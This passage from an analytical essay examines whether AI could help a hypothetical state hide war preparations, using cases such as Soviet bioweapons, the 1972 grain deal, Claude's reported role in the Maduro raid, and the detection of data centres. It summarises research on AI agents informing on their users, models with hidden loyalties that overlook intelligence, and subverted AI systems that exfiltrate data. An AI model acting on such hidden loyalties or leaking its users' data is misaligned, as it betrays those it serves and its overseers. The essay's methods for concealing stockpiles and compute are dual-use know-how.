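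The most likely explanation is that most of the staff didn't officially know what they were working on. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes extreme compartmentalisation and a classification level above even that of the nuclear programme. Access required a special permit called F clearance, which about 30 of the 4,200 staff had at Vector, the main virus institute. If the same share of all 50,000 staff had it, that would be about 360 people, and even the higher p would then give only a 19 per cent chance of exposure in fifteen years. Many scientists without clearance must have guessed what the work was for, so the number who could have exposed the programme was somewhere between 360 and 50,000.

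Soviet officials kept the number of people who knew Biopreparat's secret small without AI, by giving most employees a false account of their work. A government that already does this well has less to gain from replacing staff with AI. AI also couldn't have replaced many of Biopreparat's employees, such as those who built fermenters or ran workshops and garages.

The people who exposed the programme were among the last that a government would replace with AI. Pasechnik was a director, and Alibek, who defected in 1992, was near the top. Western governments had suspected a programme, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed one ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

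They had also missed a large clue when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that a Russian magazine reported an explosion there that November. Western agencies alleged a breach of the treaty, but Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only in 1992. Davis recalls a senior British official calling the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979, even after the release. Sverdlovsk would count as the end of the secret in Grimes's model, but the programme continued for another decade.

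Some of the Soviet biological weapons programme is still secret. Almost everything outsiders know about it came from Biopreparat's employees. The defence ministry's own institutes had about 15,000 workers, and Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that these institutes were as closed as in Soviet times.

### New people and new records

AI also lets new people into a secret, because somebody has to build the model, host it and repair the machines. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude reached secret American networks through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and software from Palantir, a data company. Three companies, including Claude's developer, Anthropic, were therefore involved before any official used it. Contractors can leak secrets, as Edward Snowden did while working for the National Security Agency. The few engineers who maintain such a system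 may also be able to see far more than the analysts it replaces.

The system also keeps records. In a traditional staff, the plan for the strait would be scattered across offices and people's memories, and a spy in the oil ministry would learn only about oil. An AI system that has helped with every part may hold the whole plan in stored questions and drafts, where a single spy could find it. Biopreparat's compartments protected it from this kind of loss.

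Records can also prove what would otherwise remain rumour. Hagen notes that the Watergate informant Deep Throat couldn't bring down President Nixon alone, and that many of the crimes might never have been widely acknowledged without the White House's own tape recordings. A log of Ardovia's officials asking how long their neighbour's hospitals would last in a blockade would be just as hard to deny. The officials could delete the logs each night, but then they couldn't check why the model had recommended a course of action or catch its mistakes.

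Thieves may be able to steal a government's secrets from inside a data centre. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres lease space to several companies at once. Short-term contractors constantly swap the servers, and a contractor could plant a listening device or fit an altered part. Shah and Feldman mainly worry about Chinese firms stealing American models. A sensible government would keep its war plans out of a shared building, but it would still need technicians it could trust.

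AI could also make a human spy more effective. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, suggests that a subverted system could study how an organisation works, advise a foreign spymaster on whom to trick for information, and write code that carries data out unnoticed. The paper analyses risks and does not describe any real theft by an AI system. If it is right, AI could lower N and raise p at the same time.

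### The Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife. On 13 February, 41 days later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the story the same day in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but couldn't verify it. To Vima (2026), a Greek newspaper, also carried the Journal's report, which adds that Anthropic's usage rules forbid using Claude to facilitate violence.

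The same day, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the active operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios couldn't establish what Claude did, though the military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Albergotti reports that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but he thinks it played no meaningful part. He says language models usually make up only 10 to 20 per cent of Palantir's custom applications. The raid is therefore poor evidence that AI can plan an operation, though it is much better evidence of how a government can come into conflict with its supplier.

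The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to American officials, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. One official told Axios that the question implied disapproval, because people had been shot (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Albergotti reports that the conversation took place at a regular check-in between the companies soon after the raid, and that the Palantir executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon about it.

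Anthropic called this account false. It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners except in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic characterised the inquiry as routine, which is a little different from denying that it happened. The officials were in a contract dispute with Anthropic, and Anthropic had a business to protect, so neither version is reliable by itself.

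If the officials are right, Anthropic had to ask because it didn't know, which means the classified network had hidden the military's activity from the company that made the model. None of these reports suggests that Claude gave the raid away beforehand. People revealed Claude's role only after Maduro was in custody, when the disclosure could no longer endanger the operation.

The dispute did give people a reason to talk. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials discussed the raid while making their case to reporters. A government that relies on its own analysts also has disputes, but they don't usually involve a company with lawyers, a press office and other customers.

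### Models that refuse

The Pentagon was more worried about losing access to Claude than about leaks. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said on a podcast in March that he had imagined a safeguard or refusal stopping the software in "the next fight like this one". He took the problem to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier with no alternative. Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only model authorised for classified work.

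Hegseth had already said on 12 January that the Pentagon wouldn't use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In February a senior official told Fox News that the Pentagon might make all its contractors certify that they didn't use Anthropic's models. Around the end of the month, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using the models and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The military was still using Claude in the war with Iran in early March.

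The courts have since split over the designation, which the Pentagon made under two different rules. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge found one version unlawful retaliation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform national-security work.

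A refusal can indirectly make a secret harder to keep, because someone then has to get the work done another way. If a model declines to work out how Ardovia could ration insulin after attacking its neighbour, an official must do the job by hand, bring in an expert or ask the supplier for help. The last two options add to the number of people who know.

The Pentagon tried to prevent refusals in advance, though whether OpenAI agreed to this is disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, obtained through The Intercept's freedom-of-information lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number. OpenAI says the clause comes from an earlier draft and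 that it rejected the wording. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the clause was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

Like the Chinese military's tenders, the contract left a public trace, and anyone could read about it seven months after it was signed. A freedom-of-information lawsuit would be little use against a more closed government, but suppliers also keep copies of contracts.

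Michael responded to his dependence on Anthropic by bringing in OpenAI and xAI and seeking approval for Google's models. This makes a sudden refusal less dangerous, but it lets more companies into the secret part of the work.

### Agents with other loyalties

An AI agent might also expose its user on its own initiative. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that an agent can report whatever it knows, and so could inform on its user, its producer or other agents. This possibility undermines the case for replacing officials with AI, since a developer could train a model to have the scruples that a government hoped to avoid. No agent is publicly known to have revealed a state secret in this way. An agent can also reveal a secret by accident, for instance by emailing a foreign shipping broker for a price because nobody told it not to.

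A model could also secretly work for someone other than the government using it. Forethought warns that AI systems could have hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to put them there. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worries that such a model could become "blind" to intelligence that incriminated whoever secretly controlled it. A foreign power would have good reason to want such a model inside Ardovia's planning office.

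Ardovia could avoid many of these problems, though not the risk of bad advice, by keeping its downloaded model on machines with no outside connection. No supplier could cut off the model or read its logs, Ardovia's engineers could retrain it to refuse less, and a disloyal agent couldn't send a message out.

Suppose that AI lets a government cut its planning staff from 400 people to 40, but that it needs 60 engineers to run the system. If each person has a 40 in a million chance of exposing the plan in a given year, the chance that one of them exposes it within five years falls from about 8 per cent to 2. But if 3,000 others in the army, the ports and the oil business also know enough to give the plan away, the number of people who could expose it falls only from 3,400 to 3,100, and the chance of exposure from 47 per cent to 44.

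## Could AI help a government build up stockpiles unnoticed?

People at the ports and in the oil trade might notice some of Ardovia's extra cargoes, but few of them would see enough to work out the total. The Soviet Union exploited the same weakness without AI in the summer of 1972, when it bought more than a quarter of a year's American wheat crop before the officials running the US wheat export programme knew how much it was buying.

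### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

Severe cold had ruined much of the Soviet winter wheat, and a summer drought was making things worse. If grain companies had known how much the Soviet Union needed, they would have asked for higher prices.

John Fialka, who investigated the deal for the Washington Star that autumn, reported that two Soviet teams came to Washington at the end of June. One negotiated with American officials over credit for future grain purchases. The other, from the state trading agency Exportkhleb, phoned four of the world's largest grain companies from a hotel suite and met each one separately. When Cargill's negotiators brought up wheat, the Russians changed the subject back to corn. A CIA memo, *Washington Star Articles, "Big Soviet Wheat Deal," Parts 1 and 2*, called the newspaper's chronology "excellent and accurate" but noted an error about the Agriculture Department's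 publications.

By the end of August, six companies had sold the Soviet Union 428 million bushels of wheat, or about 11.7 million tonnes, for roughly $700 million. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), list the sales in *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*. Continental sold 197 million bushels, Louis Dreyfus 83 million, Cargill 74 million, and three smaller sellers about 75 million combined. Luttrell (1973), in *The Russian Wheat Deal Hindsight vs. Foresight*, puts the total slightly higher, at 440 million bushels, more than 80 per cent of the wheat Americans used for food in a year.

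The sellers don't seem to have known what was coming either. Five of the companies let GAO examine their records. On 4 July, the day before any of the five made the first of these sales, they had together promised to deliver 6.5 million bushels more than they had bought. A company that expected a huge order would have stocked up first. The five had to buy wheat at rising prices to fill contracts they had already signed, and on the main type of wheat, their results ranged from a profit of 2 cents a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents.

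The Agriculture Department knew that Exportkhleb's buyers were in the country and soon learned that they had bought something. But World Perspectives' *Catching Up on Exports Sales* explains that the department had no way to learn the details, because exporters treated them as confidential. Another part of the department received reports on how much grain the big traders had bought and promised to sell, but the officials who managed export subsidies weren't getting them. An assistant secretary told GAO that he had only recently discovered the reports were available. GAO thought they could have alerted officials sooner, though they came only once a week and didn't separate exports from domestic sales.

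The CIA's analysts had done better. In *Soviet Grain, and Intelligence Failure?*, Marshall (1973) told Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, that they had estimated Soviet needs fairly accurately but hadn't got the message across. A CIA brief on 19 July mentioned unconfirmed reports that the Soviet Union had already bought four million tonnes of wheat and five million of corn. By 10 August the agency was counting 21.6 million tonnes of grain and soybeans from the United States, Canada and France. The Agriculture Department preferred its own analysis, and according to Marshall, its secretary had indicated that he didn't want the CIA's reports. After decades of surpluses, the department's officials also saw foreign demand for grain as good news.

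American policy protected the buyers from the effect of their own purchases. The department paid exporters a subsidy to cover the gap between the American price and a target export price of about $1.63 a bushel. As Soviet buying pushed up the American price, the subsidy grew. GAO's daily figures for ordinary hard red winter wheat show how this worked, in cents per bushel:

| Date in 1972 | Price at a US port | Subsidy | Price after subsidy |
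|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 168.3 | 5 | 163.3 |
| 1 August | 180.5 | 16 | 164.5 |
| 24 August | 212.0 | 38 | 174.0 |
| 18 September | 249.1 | 23 | 226.1 |

In July the price at the port rose by 12 cents, while the price after subsidy rose by about one cent. The Soviet contracts also had fixed prices, so the exporters and the taxpayer bore the cost of later increases. GAO's figures imply that subsidies on the Soviet sales came to about $160 million.

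A year later American farmers were getting $4.45 a bushel, up from $1.51. The Soviet purchases were only one cause. Luttrell also cites bad harvests in other countries, changes in exchange rates and a collapse in Peru's output of fish meal, which farmers used as animal feed. Even after the news was out, traders underestimated the rise. On 15 August 1972 they agreed to pay $1.85 a bushel for wheat for delivery the following May, when the price was $2.71.

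Congress responded in August 1973 with a law that made exporters report their foreign sales every week. According to FAS's *Export Sales Reporting Program*, exporters must now also use a daily reporting system for sales of 100,000 tonnes or more of wheat, corn or certain other crops. Continental sold more than fifty times that amount to the Soviet Union in 1972.

The rule didn't end the surprises. Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting* describes how Soviet buyers outwitted American experts again in 1977, despite satellites that could observe the crops. This came to light when Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, announced a poor harvest. GAO's *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978) concluded that the reporting system had not worked as an early warning, partly because it covered only sales that companies had already made. The programme still exists and monitors more than 40 per cent of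 American farm exports in a typical year, according to the Agriculture Department (USDA, 2019), but it would not cover Ardovia's oil.

### Why large purchases move the price

In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle published a model of how much a secret buyer moves a market. In the model, one trader knows what a good is worth, while others buy and sell for unrelated reasons, as a refinery does when its tanks run low. Dealers see only total purchases minus total sales, and they use that figure to estimate what the good is worth and set the price. They can't tell who is buying, but large net purchases make it more likely that the informed trader is, so they raise the price.

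In the version with a single round of trading, the rise in price for each extra unit is:

price impact = s / (2u)

Here s is the standard deviation of the good's value, which measures how unsure the dealers are about it, and u is the standard deviation of ordinary trading volume. Dealers risk losing more to an informed buyer when the value is more uncertain, and that buyer can hide more easily when ordinary trading is heavier.

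The 2 in s/(2u) is there because the informed trader limits his buying. Suppose he knows that a barrel of oil is worth d dollars more than its starting price, and that each million barrels he buys will raise the price by k dollars. If he buys x million barrels, he expects to make x × (d − kx) million dollars. This is highest when x = d/(2k), so he stops when he has pushed the price halfway to its true value. Dealers expect him to do this, and their prices are right on average only if k = s/(2u).

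If s is 10 dollars and u is 20 million barrels, the impact is 10/40, or 0.25 dollars per million barrels. Buying 20 million barrels raises the expected price by 5 dollars. If ordinary trading were twice as heavy, the impact would be half as large, and the buyer could buy 40 million barrels with the same 5-dollar increase in the expected price.

A 5-dollar rise wouldn't be strong evidence of a secret buyer, though, because in this example ordinary trading alone would push the price up by at least that much about one time in six. Secret buying can be detected from the price only when its effect is large compared with the usual fluctuations.

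Ardovia wants 180 million barrels. If it bought them all in one month, the price would be expected to rise by 45 dollars and everyone would ask why. If it bought 5 million a month for three years, each month's purchase would add only 1.25 dollars. The pattern would still gradually become clearer, because random buying and selling partly cancels out over time while Ardovia's purchases add up. Over 36 months, ordinary trading would have a standard deviation of 120 million barrels (20 million times the square root of 36). Ardovia's 180 million would be one and a half times that, and chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. An analyst might be suspicious but couldn't be confident from the price alone.

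It's unclear from the model how long each monthly rise would last. If none of them faded, Ardovia would still raise the price by 45 dollars in total. But producers would probably respond to the first few rises by pumping more oil, which would make the total much smaller.

The Soviet buyers in 1972 did better than the trader in Kyle's model could have. Dealers in the model see the combined order, but each grain company saw only its own part and agreed to a fixed price before learning of the other parts. The combined order reached the market only when the companies bought the wheat.

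### How a state differs from Kyle's trader

Kyle's trader, who knows something about the oil market, buys for profit and stops when another barrel would cost him more than it earns. Ardovia's government wants enough oil to outlast a blockade, so it may keep buying at a price that would drive him away, especially as its deadline approaches. This makes the government easier to detect than the trader.

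A state is also more patient and has more ways to shape the market. It can wait for a glut, draw on its own oilfields if it has any, or order companies to hold larger stocks. It cares more about secrecy than money, so it might turn down a cheap cargo because the seller might not keep the deal quiet.

In Kyle's model, a purchase raises the price because the buyer may know something about the good's value that dealers don't. If dealers thought that most large buyers were governments stocking up as a precaution, they would raise the price less. But the model leaves out scarcity. Oil that Ardovia stores is unavailable to others, which raises the price even if nobody learns anything from the purchase.

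Finally, Kyle's trader is anonymous. Sellers of oil and wheat usually know whom they are dealing with, and a cargo has a destination.

### What AI could add

The most obvious use of AI here is to time purchases. Suppose ordinary volume has a standard deviation of 10 million barrels in a quiet month and 30 million in a busy one, and that the price returns to its earlier level between the two months. Ardovia wants to buy 20 million barrels in total. If it buys 10 million each month, the price rises by $5 in the quiet month and $1.67 in the busy one, and Ardovia pays about $67 million more than if its purchases had no effect on the price. If it buys 5 million in the quiet month and 15 million in the busy one, the price rises by $2.50 in both, and the extra cost falls to $50 million.

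A perfect forecast of trading volume would therefore save a quarter of the extra cost and halve the largest jump in price. Real forecasts would save less. For decades, financial firms have used software to break up large share orders, so better AI would improve an existing technique.

AI could be more useful for finding favourable conditions that nobody has noticed. For Soviet grain buyers in 1972, the most valuable fact to know was that American subsidies would absorb much of the price rise. The subsidy rules were public, but somebody had to read them and work out what would happen if a single buyer wanted 400 million bushels. A language model could look for similar openings in the trade rules of a hundred countries. It could also identify which of Ardovia's purchases would trigger a report.

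AI agents could also do well at coordinating many buyers. The Soviet team had to keep its story consistent with six sellers. Ardovia might buy through thirty companies, each ordering three cargoes, and have agents track every negotiation. Few people would need to know the total, and no seller would handle a suspicious amount. But someone would still have to set up the thirty companies, sign their contracts and satisfy banks that want to know who owns them. In 1972 a handful of experienced traders managed with telephones and a hotel suite, so a lack of negotiating skill probably isn't what stops most governments from doing the same.

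However well AI times and divides the purchases, Ardovia still needs 90 large tankers to bring in the oil. They all unload in its ports, where the same harbour pilots and customs officers can count them. To store the oil, Ardovia would need almost 290 steel tanks, each roughly 80 metres across and holding 100,000 cubic metres, or about 630,000 barrels. It could use caverns instead, but digging them takes years and produces a great deal of rock. At 70 dollars a barrel, the oil alone would cost $12.6 billion, and that money has to leave the country through banks.

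AI can reduce the evidence of stockpiling in prices and in any one seller's records much more than it can reduce the physical evidence. It might help an official choose a plausible explanation for new storage tanks, but anyone with a satellite photograph could still see them. Compact, valuable goods such as gold or AI chips are easier to hide.

### How China spreads its reserves

Ardovia could also hide its reserve among companies' ordinary business stocks. China already mixes state and commercial stocks, though it has declared reasons for doing so, including food security, stable prices and protection against a blockade.

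*China's Stockpiling* (2026), from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, describes how China runs its reserves. The National Food and Strategic Reserves Administration, which has 26 provincial agencies, plans the reserves and reports to the government's main economic planning body. Sinograin, a state-owned company, manages most of the food reserves, with private companies working under its authority. COFCO, another state-owned company, trades food around the world. Four big state oil companies hold a large share of the crude oil, and the China Mineral Resources Group keeps iron ore at more than a dozen ports.

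China's energy law directs the state to coordinate government and company reserves, and a recent revision of its mineral resources law emphasises the link between the two. The state has sometimes enforced this link directly. In 2014, the reserve agency's predecessor bought nearly 10,000 tonnes of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, from the country's six largest producers. It also told them to store part of their own output.

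In America the government controls the strategic reserves. In China, according to The Economist's *Why is Xi Jinping building secret commodity stockpiles in China*, private tanks, silos and warehouses are also part of the stockpile, because officials can use them in a crisis. Oil in a refinery's tank might be next month's petrol or part of a war reserve, and its purpose can change with a phone call that wouldn't show up in satellite images. Mixing commercial and strategic stocks therefore hides the purpose of the oil better than the quantity. Outsiders can still estimate the total, such as about 1.3 billion barrels of crude in mid-2024, but they can't tell how much of it the government would keep in reserve.

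China's statisticians have also stopped publishing figures for stocks of many commodities, and the government keeps the locations of many oil sites secret. But the 2025 budget publicly set aside the equivalent of €16.7 billion for reserves of grain, oil, gas and other materials. Officials also often cite a grain storage capacity of 730 million tonnes, although Institut Montaigne found no independent way to check that figure.

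Buying when prices are low gives China a commercial explanation for its purchases. Its reserve agency bought metals during the 2008 financial crisis and again in 2012–13 and 2015–16, when demand or prices were weak, then sold some in 2021 to bring prices down. It reportedly bought nearly 100,000 tonnes of nickel in the months after December 2024, during a glut. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the government is making such a purchase to support its smelters, get a bargain or prepare for a war. The Economist found the more recent buying striking partly because commodities were expensive.

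Spreading stocks among so many holders has drawbacks. Researchers at a Chinese government institute concluded that weak central planning had led different bodies to build duplicate storage and waste land. Stored food also spoils. Officials say that grain losses have fallen from 8 per cent to 1 per cent in a decade, but the reserve agency has had corruption cases, and local managers have a strong incentive to hide missing grain. AI could help detect false reports by comparing warehouse records with deliveries, electricity bills and sensor readings. This would give the government a better idea of what it owned, but a spy who gained access to the combined records would learn the same.

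Ardovia has fewer companies it could use to conceal its stockpiling. It could pass a law requiring refiners to keep 60 extra days of oil for hard winters, which would account for 60 million of the 180 million barrels. The law would be public and look quite ordinary. The government would still need to explain or hide the other 120 million barrels.

### Stocks that take up no space

A government can stockpile information that would be useful in a conflict, such as undisclosed flaws in other countries' software or methods for breaking the codes that protect their messages. This information fits on a memory stick, so it needs no cargoes or tanks. No goods cross a border, so a material balance can't detect the collection, and no market price rises as it grows.

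AI has become very good at finding weaknesses in ciphers and software. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that researchers had found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both. The company had already shown that the same model could find and exploit software flaws on its own.

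The results announced on 5 December were more serious, and the public knows far less about them. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to flaws in some of the cryptography on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. They don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

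The two companies didn't name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government promptly and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) recounts that the government made the first announcement on 2 December, when three federal agencies said American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

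For some period before 2 December, then, the US government knew about a weakness in widely used codes that the rest of the world didn't. There is no public evidence that it used this knowledge against anyone or asked the companies to stay silent for longer, though it could have tried to do either. A government that made the discovery in its own laboratory could have kept secret which algorithms were weak, how to attack them and the fact that a weakness existed. The United States gave up only the last of these secrets with the announcement. Even that helps rivals, who now know that there is something to find and that it isn't in the post-quantum standards.

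A government that keeps such a discovery secret leaves its own systems exposed to anyone else who makes it. Unlike stored oil, the discovery also loses value if someone else makes it. In this case, two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, and they warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If five other laboratories each had an independent 30 per cent chance of making the same discovery within a year, there would be about an 83 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

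The government could protect its own systems quietly, but replacing their cryptography is a big job. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying and still expect to need until the first half of 2027. A country would have to instruct thousands of engineers, and a sudden rush might make others wonder why. It would have a plausible cover story, because many organisations were already switching to prepare for the expected threat from quantum computers.

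A stockpile of software flaws has a different weakness, because each flaw lasts only until somebody repairs or replaces the software, and defenders can use AI to search for flaws too. In August 2026 a group of companies wrote in an open letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years". If Ardovia found a flaw in its rival's harbour software in the first year of its plan, the flaw might well be gone by the fifth. It would do better to keep a capable model and look for new flaws shortly before it needed them, which would leave little to discover except the computers that ran the model.

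Using a secret of this kind can also give it away. During the Second World War, Britain read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine, and it often sent out a reconnaissance plane before attacking a convoy so that the Germans would think the plane had found it. The secret lasted until the 1970s, even though thousands of people worked on the codebreaking. If Ardovia could read its neighbour's naval messages, it would risk revealing this every time it used them to position its ships.

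## Could a government hide the AI computing capacity itself?

If Ardovia relies on a capable model to find software flaws when it needs them, it has to hide the computers instead of the flaws. How hard that is depends mainly on how many computers it has. A hundred AI chips fit in a shipping container that looks ordinary from outside. The 100,000 H100-equivalents that Ardovia wants would draw about 100 megawatts, and nobody has publicly proven whether a determined government could hide them.

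### What gives a data centre away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a data centre's cooling system has to match its power supply. Much of the cooling and power equipment usually stands outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation.

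The fans are especially useful because analysts can count and measure them. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and fans. On one Google building in Omaha, its analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the building implied. The analysts then convert cooling into power and use the likely type of chip to estimate how many chips there are. Misidentifying the equipment can make the estimate badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

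Construction is easier to spot than a finished building. Free, low-resolution satellite images can show cleared land and new roofs. In the United States, companies also need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits often list the number and size of the generators. Ardovia's government could keep its permits secret, so its neighbours would have less information than analysts have about sites in Texas.

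Buying chips creates records of orders, payments and deliveries, and the site needs people to install and repair the chips, though a small site needs few. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, suggests also watching for job adverts and unusual water use.

### What outsiders have found so far

Epoch AI now tracks 96 sites, up from 86 in September. It estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest is probably missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, rather than because anyone has hidden it.

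Its analysts usually start with a lead. After the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, saw a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found some sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in an Ohio business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

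Searching a whole country without a lead is much harder. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an image analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to identify this way. The study found satellite images better suited to checking what a company says about a known site. In April 2025, for example, the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus site, but photographs from a hired aircraft showed 35.

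Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best public test at about the size Ardovia wants. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its working capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has more AI computing capacity than any other known data centre.

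The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that its buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, so Cottier and Bye left it out. They estimated room for 286 megawatts of computing hardware from the cooling equipment on four other buildings. They could also tell that some buildings were running, because spinning cooling fans left coloured "ghosts" in an image and there seemed to be water vapour above one of the towers.

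The satellite images couldn't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their models from Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the estimate of computing capacity also uses a reported figure of about 76 per cent for how full the area's server racks are. A government trying to mislead its rivals could falsify figures like these, so the estimate of Horinger's power is more reliable than the estimate of its computing capacity.

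Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony had made the project public. The first building was running by June 2025, so a rival relying only on satellite images would have had 20 months' warning.

### How detection weakens with size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how these signs fade as a site gets smaller, starting with sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to humanity.

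A site with computing capacity equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips produces about 10 megawatts of heat. The chips need a building of only about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling usually needs tall towers on the ground or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones. That is still many smaller buildings, so an analyst has to look for cooling equipment that is far too big for the building it serves. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most sites of this size.

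A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents produces about one megawatt of heat and can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, with outdoor units similar to the air conditioning on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Even a detailed photograph taken from an aircraft would show nothing unusual about the container.

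Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. A power company would easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. A 100-kilowatt data centre is one of millions of mid-sized customers. The searcher also needs the power company's cooperation, which Ardovia's neighbours wouldn't get. A site with its own generators may not appear in the records.

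Much of the evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts comes from Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier, a 2025 program for recognising data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They don't say how many larger sites there were, but if there were 20, a program that misses one in eight on average would still have about a 7 per cent chance of finding them all. The four misses are weak evidence too, because a program that finds half of all small sites on average would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

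Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. Intelligence services may be able to find smaller sites, since they have better satellites than the public and can combine images with intercepted messages and informants' reports.

The amount of computing behind a given heat signature also depends on how efficient the chips are. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the computing hardware at Colossus 2 draws about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Horinger's less efficient Huawei chips draw about 2.1. Ten megawatts would support nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's. A country that can buy the newest chips can hide more than twice as much computing behind the same cooling equipment, and the amount will grow as chips improve.

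### Counting the missing chips

Searchers can also start with the chips instead of the buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so outsiders can draw up a material balance, which compares the number of chips made with the number whose owners are known. The number left over limits how large a hidden site could be.

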